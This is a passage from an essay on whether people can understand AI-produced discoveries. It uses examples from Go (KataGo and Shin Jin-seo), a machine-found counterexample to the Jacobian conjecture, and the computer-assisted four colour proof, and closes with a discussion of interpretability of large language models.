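Still, if the novelty filter worked, people could learn at least a few of the ideas that set AlphaZero's play apart from human play. Schut and colleagues gave the players a fixed amount of time, so Deutsch could argue that the players didn't improve on five of the concepts because they needed longer. McGinn could reply that nobody has yet tested the hard concepts.

### Go players after AlphaGo

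Professional Go players have been learning from machines for a decade. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. If the program's move gave a 55 percent chance and the player's gave 51, the gap was four percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

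When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, other players could study only its moves, which seems to have helped them little. Their play clearly improved after October 2017, when open-source programs began to show how they rated each position and how they would answer any alternative move. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn more when they can see an AI's reasoning as well as its actions. But players had also had another 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's style, so the timing alone doesn't show that seeing the reasoning caused the improvement. The "reasoning" they saw was a set of continuations and winning chances, which taught them about Go but not about what the network's neurons were doing.

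Professionals began to play more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these became associated with better decisions, but some may have been copied directly from a program. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studies the program KataGo every morning and told MIT Technology Review that he constantly thinks about why it chose a move, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). According to the same article, as quoted in a 2026 forum post by towforce, even he doesn't understand all its moves. Another leading professional said that it seemed to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

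In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth roughly 18 points, and won two of three games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without the past ten years of learning, even three stones would have been difficult.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo opened the second game with one of the long standard sequences that players have learned from AI, and that Shin Jin-seo followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake. He could have done that from memory. Later he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, although KataGo calculated that a fight lowered his chance of winning. No memorised sequence reaches that far into a game, so he must have been relying on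 his own understanding of the position.

Three games are too few to measure the gap between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, and Shin noted that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which probably helped him. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026), he had said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. But part of the remaining gap comes from calculation rather than from ideas that people can't grasp. KataGo can reportedly consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, so a player who understood every one of its concepts would still lose.

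### A counterexample that people could absorb

In mathematics, people can sometimes work out afterwards why a machine's answer is right. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had found a counterexample using the company's language model Fable 5.

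The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian, the table of slopes the J-lens is named after. Its determinant is a single number calculated from that table. If the determinant at some point isn't zero, no two inputs close enough to that point give the same output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two inputs anywhere give the same output, and another polynomial map can undo the first. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

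The counterexample has three variables:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some algebra can check this, though it takes patience. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

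Checking the formula doesn't explain why it works, and at first it looked like a miracle. Within days of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that the determinant of such a map could have well over a thousand non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. The exact count is 1,329, and three polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao gives 1,299 terms and counts the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial.) A blind search would have been very unlikely to find the formula.

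Others had already explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote the explanation with as little advanced mathematics as he could. His version starts with a map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. This map can give the same output for three different inputs. For example, three inputs give (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of the three factors can be the linear polynomial.

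Close to any one of those inputs, however, different inputs give different outputs. Suppose the linear factor is t − 1 and the product changes very slightly. The product's roots move a little from 1, 2 and 3, and the linear factor must still be the one with its root near 1. So the map gives some outputs more than once overall, but never near any single input, a combination the conjecture ruled out.

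Doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic one leaves the product unchanged, so Tao adds an equation that fixes their relative size. He then sets a suitable coefficient of the product to 1, which cuts the problem down to three dimensions and lets polynomials translate the remaining pairs into triples of numbers and back. He can verify by calculation that this step works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

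*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes another approach, using some simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula. It leaves the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's derivation produces them, though through a calculation he would like to understand better.

An opaque process had produced a result that people could check in an afternoon and largely understand within days. But they understood the output, not the network that made it. Tao's post explains why the map has its surprising properties but not how the model produced it, and the model's weights are as opaque as before. Tao also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations, so even the work of understanding the result wasn't purely human.

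Like the heart, the map is easier to understand than the process that produced it. But it is weak evidence about machine discoveries in general, because it fits on three lines and mathematicians already had the concepts to explain it.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

The four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour, has a much longer proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than 1,000 hours of computer time, making it the first major theorem with a computer-assisted proof, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

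The strategy is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest regions. Suppose this map had a region with only three neighbours. Shrinking that region away would leave a smaller map, and four colours would be enough for it. The region could then be put back and coloured, because its neighbours use at most three of the four colours. So the smallest five-colour map can't contain such a region. Appel and Haken listed more than a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one. They used a computer to rule out each arrangement in a similar but much more laborious way.

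Appel and Haken wrote that nobody could check their proof without a computer. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that it was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could go through every step and see that it was right. He thought it had a gap that Appel and Haken had filled with the results of "a well-thought-out experiment".

Paul Teller soon replied that surveying a proof is how people check that it is one, not part of what makes it one, so better ways of checking can replace it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof relied on experience but denied that this was new, since long sums, even those done by hand, also rely on the person or device that does them. These are good replies on whether we know the theorem is true. Neil Robertson and colleagues published a simpler computer-assisted proof in 1997, and Georges Gonthier later had a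 proof checker verify every step, so few people doubt the result today.

The replies don't help as much with understanding. Secco and Pereira note in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that some of the early criticism concerned the proof's apparent lack of structure and elegance. A proof checker can't resolve that complaint, because someone can be certain that all the arrangements fail and still feel that they don't know why four colours are enough.

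A group can understand something that no member understands alone. Nobody knows every part of an airliner, but each part has an engineer who knows it and can explain it to the others. Many of the cases in the four colour proof have no such person, but people still understand the proof in outline. They know why the list of cases is sufficient, what the program does with each case, and why a correct result proves the theorem.

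An explanation of a large language model might also have so many parts that only another AI could survey them all. Whether it would count as human understanding depends on what people could do with it. If they knew its general plan, could ask about any part and follow the answer, and could predict what would happen if that part were changed, it would be strange to deny that they understood the model. If they received only a verdict that the model was safe, confirmed by a trusted program, they would know something valuable without understanding the model. The Alignment Research Center's explanations, which could be as large as the network, might support only this kind of knowledge. An AI that guided people through the explanation would also be harder to trust than a proof checker, because it would be a network that nobody had explained.

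Claim 4 therefore depends on how much help people may have. If an AI can do the understanding for them, humans can "understand" anything, and the claim is trivially false. If each person has to hold the whole explanation in mind unaided, the claim is also true of any ordinary operating system and has nothing to do with training. The version worth arguing about lets people use tools and divide up the work, but requires that somebody be able to follow each part. The chess study modestly supports the view that people can do this, since the grandmasters apparently learned some of AlphaZero's ideas separately, from a few examples each. A tangled network might be harder to divide into parts.
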